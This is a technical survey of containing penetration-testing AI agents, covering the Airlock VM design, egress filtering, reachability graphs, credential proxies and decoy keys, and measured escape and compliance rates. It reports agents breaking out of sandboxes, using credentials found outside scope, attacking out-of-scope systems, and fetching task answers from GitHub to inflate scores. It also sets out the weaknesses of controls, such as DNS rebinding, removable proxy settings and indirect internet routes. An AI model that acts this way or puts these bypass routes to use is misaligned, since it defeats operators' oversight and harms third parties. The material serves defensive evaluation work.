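Many penetration-testing tools need administrator rights, which ordinary coding agents rarely need. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), which examines the security of penetration-testing agents, explains that these tools build their own network packets or work directly with memory. A container doesn't normally permit this, so operators grant it extra privileges. In every agent tested for the paper, the working processes ran as administrator inside the container. Each added privilege gives the agent's code more of the host's kernel to attack.

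Developers sometimes grant tools far more privileges than they need. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested a container product whose source code hard-coded a "privileged" setting. The setting disabled four protective layers that the underlying container engine supported, including the filter on system calls. Customers couldn't restore these layers without editing the product.

gVisor's developers were more cautious. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that they turned off hand-built packets by default, even for programs that hold the usual privilege, so an administrator has to enable them separately. That is safer, but some scanning tools won't work until someone changes the setting, and the change gives back part of the protection.

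In a virtual machine, the agent can be administrator of its own kernel without having any rights on the host, which suits security tools much better. But the agent can then change the controls inside the machine, so they offer little protection. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, and only the two enforced from outside would still work if an agent gained full control inside it.

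### Airlock

To keep working after an agent breaks out of its sandbox, a control has to run somewhere the agent still can't reach. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentKernel* that even leading governance tools often run in the same process as the agent, so a compromise of that process also puts the policy at risk. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent has already taken over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel. Their design, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, keeps the policy, credentials and audit log in a separate virtual machine, the Airlock VM.

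The agent's VM and the Airlock VM are both confidential virtual machines, which means that the processor and its firmware protect their memory from each other and from the host. The agent's VM has no disk or network connection of its own, so the Airlock VM provides it with a virtual file system and a virtual socket. The firmware lets the agent's VM share memory only with the Airlock VM, and neither the agent nor the host can change that rule while the machines are running.

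If the retailer's testers used Airlock, the faulty script would first be subject to Landlock rules inside the agent's VM. If the agent had already disabled those rules, the request to open the other client's report would still travel through the shared memory to the Airlock VM, which treats it as untrusted. Software there would resolve the path, without following links out of the shared folder, and check it against the file policy. The policy doesn't allow access to that report, so the Airlock VM would refuse the request and log the attempt. Network requests go through a similar check. The agent holds only dummy credentials, which the Airlock VM replaces with real ones in approved requests.

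The file guarantee is limited because the policy engine chooses rules according to the user account behind each request, and the kernel in the agent's VM supplies that account's identity. An agent that controls the kernel could presumably claim to be a more privileged user and get that user's access. Testers would therefore be wise to keep other clients' files out of the shared folder.

Airlock's security depends on the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock VM, including a Linux kernel. It also depends on the user choosing a sensible policy. It does not depend on the host's operating system, which may even be working with the agent. Under those assumptions, file and network policy, credential handling and logging all continue to work after the agent's VM is compromised. If the agent found a network route around the Airlock VM, it still wouldn't have the real credentials.

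If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM, enforcement and credential protection end, and anything logged afterward is worthless as evidence, but earlier log entries survive. The VM links each entry to the previous one with a cryptographic hash and sends entries in batches to an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. New encrypted web connections have to wait until the ledger has recorded them, but file accesses don't, so an attacker could erase the last few seconds of file-access entries. The ledger also limits how much detail each batch can hold, so after a very busy period it may preserve only a count of some entries.

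Several things would defeat the guarantees:

- a flaw in the processor, the firmware or the Airlock VM's handling of hostile requests
- physical access to the machine
- a policy that permits too much
- misuse of a service that the policy permits

The last of these matters most in penetration testing, because Airlock can't block the indirect route through the shop to the payroll server. The agent could also leak information to a cooperating host through the timing of its actions. Airlock reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

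The performance figures are approximate because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available. Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that the system worked, then measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the missing features in software. Most file operations slowed by 14% or less. Small writes took 2.5 times as long when they had to reach the disk immediately, and bulk data transfer between the two machines was 51% to 70% slower than between programs in a single machine.

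In another test, an agent did 12 everyday tasks six times each. The average time per task rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Logging to the outside ledger raised it to 95 seconds, mostly because the agent had to wait about 0.26 seconds for the ledger at each new encrypted web connection. An everyday task opened about 15 such connections, but a security scan can open thousands. At the same rate, 1,000 connections made one after another would add more than four minutes.

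A more basic problem for offensive work is that the prototype probably doesn't support tools that build their own packets, because it runs the agent in a container without administrator rights and relays only ordinary connections and domain-name lookups. The testers could give the agent more rights inside its own VM without removing the outer boundary, but they would still need to extend the relay.

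### Untested assumptions

If the firmware leaves the agent's VM with only two ways to reach files and networks, and the Airlock VM handles both correctly, then taking over the agent's VM can't remove Airlock's checks. A reviewer therefore knows that the firmware and the Airlock VM have to be right. In a conventional container, the components that have to be right include the host's entire kernel.

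The argument can't establish that those components are right. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that a sandbox is effective only if it mediates every relevant effect. *AgentKernel* calls its boundary "architecturally non-bypassable" and supports that claim with a security analysis and a comparison with other systems. One forgotten connection in the finished system, like the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy network, would make that claim false.

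Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of new code, most of it in parts of the system that the design has to trust. This code handles requests from an agent that may be fully hostile, which is where a mistake would do the most damage. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed, which is a reason for caution about Airlock's new code.

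The published evaluation measures speed and checks that the functions work, but it doesn't include an attack on the Airlock VM. The firmware protections have also not yet run on their intended hardware. A more informative test would give a capable agent full control of its own virtual machine, as the threat model assumes, and let it try to break into the Airlock VM.

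## Controlling network routes and credentials

An agent that can't escape its virtual machine can still do damage through the machine's network connections and any passwords or keys it holds. The agent needs some of this access to reach its target and usually a few supporting services, so testers have to decide which connections to permit and how much access each password or key should give.

### One request on its way out

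Suppose the agent testing the retailer's web shop needs another scanning tool, and the testers have agreed to let it download tools from one public package registry. Its code requests a file using the registry's domain name. The request goes through name lookup, routing, a firewall and a proxy, each of which has different information about it.

Name lookup turns the registry's name into an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. The server that answers these queries, called a resolver, can refuse names that aren't on a list. Queries can also leak data, because an agent could put stolen data into the name it looks up, and whoever runs that domain would receive it. NVIDIA recommends limiting sandboxes to trusted resolvers for this reason, though that helps only if the resolver refuses to pass on queries for unlisted names. The proxy in *Tracekit Box* doesn't look up an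 unlisted name until a person has approved the connection.

The owner of a permitted domain name can also point it at an internal address, or change the address after the check but before the connection, a trick known as DNS rebinding. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a guard that looks up all of a name's addresses once, rejects internal ones and then connects only to the addresses it checked. The rejected addresses include that of the cloud metadata service, from which a cloud machine can retrieve information about itself, often including temporary credentials.

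Traffic can't reach a destination without a route to it, so testers can put the sandbox on a private network with very few exits. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a testing system for coding agents that gives the agent's environment at most two exits: a relay for requests to the language model and a proxy for all other traffic.

A firewall can check a connection's destination address, port and protocol, but *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that these reveal little about what the connection is for. Installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Outside services also change their addresses, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) concludes that IP-based rules are insufficient and that the network needs rules that match domain names.

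A proxy makes the connection on the agent's behalf, so it receives the hostname the agent requested. Some proxies also decrypt the traffic, check it and re-encrypt it. The proxy in *AgentBouncer* does this and can check the full web address, the contents of the request and whether it reads or sends data. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe a similar proxy that they built while training groups of agents. Decryption works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes adding that certificate to several lists of trusted certificates and configuring common package managers to use it.

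The agent's download passes all four stages. An upload to the same registry would also have an acceptable name, route, address and port, so only a proxy that decrypts traffic could distinguish it from a download.

### Denial by default

Sandboxes usually block every connection except those on an approved list, because a list of forbidden destinations can't cover the whole internet and a persistent agent may well find something it omits. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to older research on networks that are "off by default", where a sender needs explicit permission to contact anyone. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also asks outside cyber evaluators to permit only one outside connection, to the model's API.

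*InferD* (2026), which describes a decoy AI server for studying attackers, warns that container software gives containers unrestricted outbound access by default. The software changes the host's firewall directly, so higher-level firewall settings don't catch this traffic. *InferD* fixes the problem with a kernel rule that drops new outgoing connections from the user account that runs the decoy.

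Like the file controls described earlier, network rules have to sit where the agent can't change them. Operators often use a setting inside the sandbox to send its traffic through a proxy, but *Arctic-SWE* (2026) notes that the model can see and remove this setting. Zarov and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights inside the sandbox, so an agent could rewrite almost any file there. The researchers therefore kept the rules in the proxy and the cluster's network policy, which nothing inside the sandbox can change.

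A proxy can have flaws too. The design in *Who Grades the Agent?* adds firewall rules on the host that stop the proxy and the relay from reaching the host or private addresses, even if either is compromised. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. Raftari expects rules enforced outside the agent's computing environment to withstand more attacks than a proxy run within it, but offers this as a hypothesis to test.

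Operators also need to check that network rules are actually installed. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that labelled some sandboxes as having no outbound access. In a live check, all six labelled sandboxes reached the internet, because only a modified version of the sandbox-creation software installed the block. The service now applies the label only when it also installs the rules. In another check, an unrelated workload could send commands into sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked, so each sandbox now requires callers to present its own access token.

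*Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under security restrictions, uses probes to catch this kind of mistake. Before the agent starts, one set of probes checks that each forbidden operation fails. Another tries to bypass the restrictions, for example by connecting to a numeric address or an unusual port. A third set checks that permitted operations still work, since a sandbox with a broken network would pass the first two.

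### Indirect routes and the reachability graph

Services that a sandbox is allowed to contact may still have internet access even when the sandbox itself doesn't. An internal package mirror, for example, may fetch missing packages from the internet when the agent requests them. In July 2026, OpenAI's test workloads had no direct internet access but reached the internet through a shared package service.

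A reachability graph can show such routes before an agent finds them. It has a point for each machine or service, and an arrow from one to another if the first can open a connection to the second. The table lists the arrows for a small, invented evaluation.

| From | To | Purpose of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Practice target | The exercise itself |
| Sandbox | Package mirror | Installing tools |
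| Sandbox | Log collector | Recording the run |
| Sandbox | Model relay | Sending requests to the language model |
| Package mirror | Internet | Fetching packages it doesn't have |
| Log collector | Alert service | Reporting errors |
| Alert service | Internet | Messaging staff |
| Model relay | Model provider | Running the model |
| Model provider | Internet | Web searches on the model's behalf |

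The sandbox has no arrow to the internet, so the evaluators could truthfully say that the agent has no direct access. To check the stronger claim of "no internet", they start with the set *R* = {sandbox}, add everything that *R* has an arrow to, and repeat until nothing new appears. The claim is safe only if the internet never enters *R*. Here the first round adds the target, the mirror, the log collector and the relay. The second adds the alert service, the model provider and the internet, which the mirror can reach, so the claim is not safe.

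One path is enough to disprove the claim, but the evaluators need all of them in order to fix it:

- sandbox → package mirror → internet
- sandbox → log collector → alert service → internet
- sandbox → model relay → model provider → internet

The evaluators can cut the first path by loading the mirror with a fixed set of packages and disconnecting it, and the second by showing alerts on an internal screen. They can only narrow the third, because the agent needs the model. By default, the relay in *Who Grades the Agent?* forwards only requests to run the model. This blocks web search and code execution on the provider's side, as well as file storage on the provider's account, where one run could leave material for another. The path stays on the graph, but its safety now depends on the relay's filter, so the evaluators know to concentrate their testing there.

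An arrow shows that a connection is possible, but the agent may not be able to do much with it. A mirror that fetches only named packages gives the agent little control over where the mirror sends requests. A logging service might carry data out but bring nothing back. If the agent is good at finding software flaws, though, evaluators should draw an arrow for every connection the network permits, not just the ones each service normally makes, because a compromised mirror can make any connection its firewall allows. Evaluators can check the graph for missing points against Raftari's list of indirect routes to test, which includes name lookup, cloud metadata, logging, screenshot services and stores for build files.

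### Keys outside the sandbox

Testers issue some credentials for a test, such as a test account on the shop or a key for the model's API, and the agent may find others as it works. Issued credentials are easier to control because the testers choose what each one gives access to and can often avoid sharing it with the agent.

A credential proxy holds the key outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. *Caging the Agents* adopted this method after an audit found keys scattered through start-up scripts, settings files and working folders. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse the proxy for as long as the access lasts, but can't steal the key and use it elsewhere. The proxy also limits the rate, destination and size of requests. Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, handles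 keys similarly.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a product of this kind from their own company, Corvic AI. Code in the sandbox made a successful authenticated request to GitHub. Further probes didn't find the key in the sandbox's settings or files, or in requests to unrelated sites. All 16 probes gave the expected result. Separately, the proxy sent a key in a form that the receiving service didn't accept, so the request failed, but the key wasn't exposed. Sixteen probes are a small sample, and they didn't cover redirects or DNS rebinding, two obvious ways to make a proxy send a key to the wrong place.

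A proxy also doesn't reduce what a key can do. If the key can delete records, an agent that never sees it can still ask the proxy to delete them. Kenney and colleagues rated threats on a scale where 25 is the highest priority. They judged that their product lowered the rating for keys pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the rating for keys with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' own ratings, but the difference makes sense.

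*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) narrows the permission itself. The agent asks a broker, a separate program that holds the keys, for permission to do one kind of action, such as sending data in a set format to one page on one host. It receives a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and number of uses. For remote commands, the broker checks the other machine's identity and runs the command itself. This approach suits supporting services better than targets, because a penetration tester can't list every command in advance. *CapSeal* also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the operating system under the broker, so for an offensive agent the broker should run on a different machine from the agent.

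### One leaked key and a thousand runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a capture-the-flag task 1,000 times, and each run saves its files to its own folder in a shared storage service. In one set-up, all runs share one key that opens every folder and lasts 30 days. In the other, each run gets its own key, which opens only that run's folder and expires after 8 hours.

| If one key leaks | Shared key | Separate keys |
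|---|---|---|
| Folders it opens | 1,000 | 1 |
| Longest time it works | 720 hours | 8 hours |
| Folders × hours | 720,000 | 8 |
| Runs that lose access when the operator cancels it | 1,000 | 1 |
| Runs that could have leaked it | 1,000 | 1 |

By this rough measure, the shared key has 90,000 times the reach, because its permissions are 1,000 times broader and it lasts 90 times as long.

Sharing a key across runs also means that one leak can expose every run's folder. Suppose each of 1,000 runs independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking its key. If the runs share a key, the chance that it leaks at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the expected number of exposed folders is about 632. If each run has its own key, the evaluator should still expect about one leak, but each leak exposes only one folder.

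Cancelling the key is also an easier decision when it stops only one run. An operator who has to halt a thousand runs to cancel a shared key may wait for more evidence, and the key keeps working in the meantime. The last row of the table matters after a leak, when investigators want to know which run caused it. Raftari calls shared administrative tokens incompatible with meaningful attribution.

The advantage disappears if the separate keys are too broad. A thousand keys that each open every folder would be as dangerous as the shared one, and there would be more of them to protect. The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, but a flaw in the service that issues the keys could expose all of them at once. Raftari also predicts that separate credentials and storage would make it harder for agents to pass techniques between runs, but this has not been tested.

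NVIDIA advises starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and having a broker supply short-lived ones as the task requires. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends dedicated test credentials, kept in a secure store and replaced after each round of testing. That schedule is sensible for a long engagement with one client but too slow for an evaluation with thousands of runs, where each key should expire when its run ends.

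### Credentials found during a test

Finding passwords is part of an offensive agent's job, but using them requires separate permission. In tests in May 2026, Google's Gemini entered real organisations' systems with credentials it had found in public repositories. Raftari responds that having access to a credential doesn't give an agent authority to use it, and that the system should verify the target and refuse unapproved credentials before any login.

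The payroll password in the retailer's test is a simple case, because the payroll server is off limits whatever the agent finds. An employee's administrator password for the shop itself is a harder case. The shop is a permitted target and logging in is a permitted action, so the allow rule described earlier would let the agent proceed. But the account might give access to customer payment details, which the mandate puts off limits, and the shop's logs would record the agent's actions under the employee's name. The mandate should therefore state whether the agent may use found credentials on permitted targets, and for which kinds of account.

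A proxy that decrypts traffic could help enforce this by comparing each login with the list of issued credentials and holding any login that doesn't match until a person approves it. This fails for protocols the proxy can't read and for logins that start from a machine the agent has already broken into. In those cases, the testers have to rely on limits at the client's end.

Decoy credentials look like real keys but open nothing, and any attempt to use one raises an alarm that the agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Raftari recommends that the secrets a workload can reach be synthetic or decoys unless the task needs working ones. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* plants decoy key files and calls them "tripwires, not detectors of intent". The response to an alarm is to contain the agent and cancel its access without first deciding what it meant to do.

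In a penetration test, a decoy key is better placed in the harness's settings folder than on the target shop's server. An agent that picks up a key on the server is doing its job, but one that takes a key from the settings folder has crossed a boundary. An untouched decoy is only weak evidence that the agent stayed within bounds, since a capable agent may recognise the decoy or take another path.

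### The needs of realistic testing

Agents need tools, and most of these can be installed before the test begins. Zarov and colleagues run the setup under a looser network policy and switch to a tighter one before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old policy, so that none outlasts the rule that permitted it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes sending package requests to internal mirrors or fixed snapshots, though some traffic still reaches outside services. For tools that nobody anticipated, *Tracekit Box* holds a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes while waiting for a person to approve it. The retailer's test runs overnight, so somebody would have to be on call to approve these connections.

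A longer list of permitted sites reduces these interruptions but weakens the boundary. *Permission Denied* allows 205 domains, adapted from the default list for a commercial coding agent. *Who Grades the Agent?* acknowledges that each permitted domain gives access to the whole service behind it, because its proxy can't check what a connection carries.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that controlling network access takes a policy rather than a single on/off setting. They had removed the answers to some coding tasks from the project history inside the sandbox, but in 24 of 66 sessions audited later, the agent had fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some package registries also supplied later versions that contained the fix, so the proxy now blocks each task's own project and its copies before it applies the general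 permission for the registry.

Blocking traffic can also change what a test measures. Yan and colleagues checked 500 known-good solutions to coding tasks, and 11 received a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound access. *Arctic-SWE* cites a study in which closing off both the project history and the network cut one model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, because the model could no longer look up answers. A lower score after isolation could therefore mean either that isolation broke the test or that it stopped the model from looking up answers. Yan and colleagues distinguish the two by checking that, under the same network conditions, a known-good solution passes and an empty one fails. Their network guards add little delay, raising the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

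Live targets are more difficult because port scans and hand-built packets can't go through a web proxy. Traffic to the shop may have to go through a gateway that checks only addresses, ports and protocols. For raw connections, even the proxy in *AgentBouncer* can check only the destination host and port, so content checks are weakest on the traffic that carries the attack.

Another problem is that a target's address, if fixed at the start of a test, may pass to someone else before the test ends. Wang and Zheng fix addresses this way to defeat DNS rebinding, and they don't support patterns such as "every name under this domain". A shop on rented cloud servers may move to a new address overnight, and the cloud company may give the old one to another customer. An agent that kept to the original address would then be attacking that customer. The repeated ownership checks described earlier can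 catch this if the gateway pauses the agent when the address changes.

One alternative is to test a copy of the live system. AWS recommends making the copy close enough to the original to give valid findings, with imitation versions of outside services where the test doesn't need real ones. When an evaluation of Anthropic's unreleased models needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

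A copy of the retailer's shop would be safe to attack, but it probably wouldn't include the forgotten connection to the payroll server, which may be the most important thing the test could find. If the retailer wants the live shop tested, the testers should ask for its firewall rules beforehand and add the shop's connections to their graph. The graph would then show the connection to the payroll server before the agent starts, while the retailer can still block it.

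## What controlled tests of sandboxes and agents show

If the retailer's payroll server is untouched in the morning, either the firewall blocked the agent's attempts to reach it, or the agent found the password and didn't use it. The first case is containment, where a boundary stops an agent that tries to cross it, and the second is compliance, where the agent doesn't try.

Researchers test these two things in nearly opposite ways. To test containment, they make sure that something attacks the boundary, and count how often it gets through. To test compliance, they leave a way across, give the agent a reason to take it and count how often it does. The two rates combine into the chance of a breach in any one run:

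P(breach) = P(agent tries) × P(boundary fails | agent tries)

If a boundary fails in 2% of the runs where an agent attacks it, an agent that attacks it in 39% of runs would cause about 8 breaches per 1,000 runs, and one that attacks it in 3% would cause fewer than one. If someone leaves the boundary open by mistake, as happened before the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, every run with an attack would result in a breach, and the totals would rise to 390 and 30.

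Published rates don't fit this formula well, because the boundary is more likely to fail against a more skilled agent, and the same agent may try to cross it far more often in one test than in another.

### Ninety-four commands against one sandbox

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, studied a design that checks an agent's commands at a policy gate and then runs the approved ones inside an operating-system sandbox. The benchmark included 117 working attack commands that Jing disguised to slip past the checks. With no protection, 115 got through. The gate and its related checks cut that to 36, and adding the sandbox cut it to 9, or 7.7% of the 117.

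The last figure came from a set of rules that predicted what the sandbox would block, so Jing had an agent submit 94 attack commands to the real sandbox.

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| The tool or shell refused the command | 57 |
| The system refused because nobody was available to approve it | 4 |
| The agent declined to run it | 5 |
| The command couldn't run in the test set-up | 10 |
| The command ran but had no effect | 11 |
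| Inconclusive | 2 |
| The command ran and took effect | 5 |

Only 66 of these outcomes are relevant to the sandbox: the 57 and 4 refusals, and the 5 commands that took effect. Three of those five commands deleted files inside the workspace, so they crossed no boundary. Leftover files that the agent had created spoiled the fourth result. The fifth command was the only genuine escape (1 in 66, or 1.5%). It deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, with no error or warning.

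Jing's model assumed that a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there. But the sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the workspace, and blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. The mistake didn't show in the totals, because the model's 7.7% was almost identical to the measured 7.6%. The model predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, but the five that did were all different ones.

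The most convincing part of the study compares commands run with and without the sandbox. Of the 88 commands Jing could compare, 45 ran only without the sandbox and none ran only with it. A simple count of blocked commands would have overstated the sandbox's effect by including attacks that would have failed anyway.

The 1.5% is a share of one list of commands, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that the next attack succeeds. A deletion on another drive would presumably work every time, so an agent that found this gap could exploit it repeatedly. The commands were also fixed, while a capable agent learns from each refusal and tries something else. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench tests that threat more closely because its agents have to find their own way out. Jing also used a single Windows machine, so the result may not apply to the Linux containers and small virtual machines that many evaluators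 use.

Even a simple containment test is easy to get wrong. At first, some of Jing's commands never reached the agent, and the scoring program mistook words in ordinary prose for refusals. Both errors produced plausible numbers. A test that turns off one boundary also needs another around it. In an early run without the sandbox, two commands reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

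Jing's protections also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, because the sandbox did not allow work in some folders where the policy gate did.

### A sandbox weakened on purpose

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a larger test of compliance, in which Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the newest version. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, two other recent models.

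The sample is large enough to show a clear improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, with the count falling from roughly 700 scenarios to fewer than 60. But Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, which could easily be chance.

These rates don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a sandbox at full strength, and they probably overstate how often models would try in ordinary work, where most tasks have a legitimate solution. But impossible tasks are common in security testing. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved among the 898 in ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can write working exploits. At a rate of 3.1%, 1,000 impossible tasks would still produce about 31 crossings.

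### Simulated incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published tests that recreated features of that summer's security incidents. An AI auditor built the test surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour. One scenario was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Other scenarios used ordinary programming jobs that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox. The table compares some of the results with those from the weakened sandbox.

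| Model | Severe harm in the simulated capture-the-flag task | Attempted escape from the simulated sandbox | Used outside files or credentials in the weakened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 21% |

The tests don't rank the models in the same order. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the worst in every scenario, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 attempting to escape more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the simulated sandbox, yet it used outside files or credentials in about a fifth of the weakened-sandbox scenarios. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a real sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, which the company rated as low severity. A score of zero on one compliance test is therefore weak evidence of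 how a model will behave in another situation.

A different experiment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic replayed records of three real incidents up to just before the original model did something harmful, then let other models take the next turn. Opus 5 held back every time on one record, about half the time on another and almost never on the third.

Simulated tools put no real system at risk. But when a language model invents the result of each command, an "escape" happens only in the generated text. The test can show that an agent is willing to cross a boundary, but it can't measure how strong a real boundary is.

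Anthropic says that the simulation's rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor actively encourages misbehaviour, and that it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) allows a rough comparison. With real internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, against 82% for severe harm in the simulation. The gap is consistent with Anthropic's warning, but it doesn't measure the simulation's error because the tasks and definitions differ.

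### Instructions and compliance

OpenAI's tests after its July 2026 incident suggest that an agent's set-up can make a very large difference to how often it goes out of scope. The company measured how often a model compromised out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The baseline used the short, generic prompts that OpenAI normally gives research models. With the harness and system prompt from its commercial products, which encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harm, OpenAI found that the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline.

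That is a relative figure. If the baseline were 50%, the new rate would be below 0.5%, and if it were 5%, below 0.05%. OpenAI gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs. The number of runs matters because an evaluator who sees no violations in *n* independent runs can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 0.5% therefore takes around 600 runs without a violation.

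OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the best case. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. It also calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage of its report and that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. Before using the same set-up for a capability evaluation, an evaluator would want to know whether it also reduces the number of tasks a model solves.

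An experiment by Anthropic separates the effects of different kinds of information. Anthropic took the record of an incident in which Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for its fictional target, replayed it with small changes, and counted how often the model went on to interact with the company's systems.

| Change to the record | Runs in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
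| A registration record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner on the system stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed this and assumed it had permission. Telling the model it lacked permission changed its behaviour, and most of what it still did under the banner was only reading. This supports Anthropic's advice to write limits as instructions, although the test didn't compare the two wordings directly. The test also covered only one model and one incident, and the operator's note arrived at the critical moment, whereas a mandate at the top of a prompt might be thousands of actions old by then.

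Instructions did much worse in Jing's test. Three models received a prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then judged 150 cases five times each. Jing reports that they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, but this figure counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent would approve its own request. If a person answers such requests, a model that asks for approval has followed the prompt.

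Jing's finding that models answer inconsistently is easier to accept. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A compliance test that runs each case once may therefore give a different result when repeated.

### Training on exploitable tasks

Anthropic has also tested one possible cause of poor compliance. Models learn partly by attempting tasks in training environments that reward success, but flaws in some environments let a model collect the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments that had such flaws. In simulated security tests, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. Anthropic ran the same simulations on the model from before this training and on several of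 its public models, and none misbehaved as badly.

In a simplified recreation of the OpenAI incident, Anthropic found that the specially trained model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%. Eight production models never did. Anthropic kept the necessary exploits simple so the test would measure willingness more than skill.

Comparing the same model before and after training is a strong design, and it makes reward hacking a plausible cause. But the study used a single, deliberately extreme training run, and another language model simulated all the tools. The comparison doesn't establish how much a normal amount of reward hacking contributes.

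People who run agents usually can't inspect how a model was trained, and tests can miss the effects of a training decision. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle. In the company's alignment tests at the time, the versions differed only slightly, within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the version without this training more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

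It is also hard to know how far to trust a developer's tests of its own models. Anthropic designs the scenarios, trains the models and decides what to publish, though it did publish the unflattering 82% figure. The more serious problem is that a developer may train its models to avoid the same kind of failure it later measures. Anthropic now makes some training tasks impossible on purpose and rewards models for stopping, which resembles the weakened-sandbox test. A lower score could therefore reflect either generally better judgement or familiarity with this type of problem. Help Net Security names three outside organisations that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, but the 3.1% is Anthropic's own measurement.

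### Damage within the mandate

An agent can stay within every boundary and still do harm. In a Stanford course project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho gave four models 30 minutes each on a practice business website and another 30 on a simulated water-treatment plant. The prompt set out rules of engagement and put every service on the target machine in scope.

Ho compared each agent's findings with a list of known flaws. A program also checked every 20 seconds whether the target still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. Availability is the share of those checks that the target passed.

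| Model | Website flaws found (of 11) | Exposures of personal records | Website availability | Plant flaws found (of 10) | Plant availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 4,659 | 65% | 8 | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 | 21,619 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The two models with perfect safety records found almost no flaws. On the website, the two models that found most of the flaws also viewed personal data thousands of times, though Ho's count includes repeated views of the same record. At the plant, Claude Haiku found far more flaws than any other model but also made an unsafe change to the controls. A safety score is informative only alongside a measure of useful work, because an agent that did nothing would score perfectly.

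An enforcement point that checked only the target, and not the mandate's limits on data and actions, would have allowed all of this.

Ho ran each combination of model and scenario only once and doesn't present the results as a ranking. By Ho's analysis, 75% of the variation in safety scores came from differences between models and 22% from how particular models fared in particular scenarios. With one run per combination, that 22% also includes random variation.

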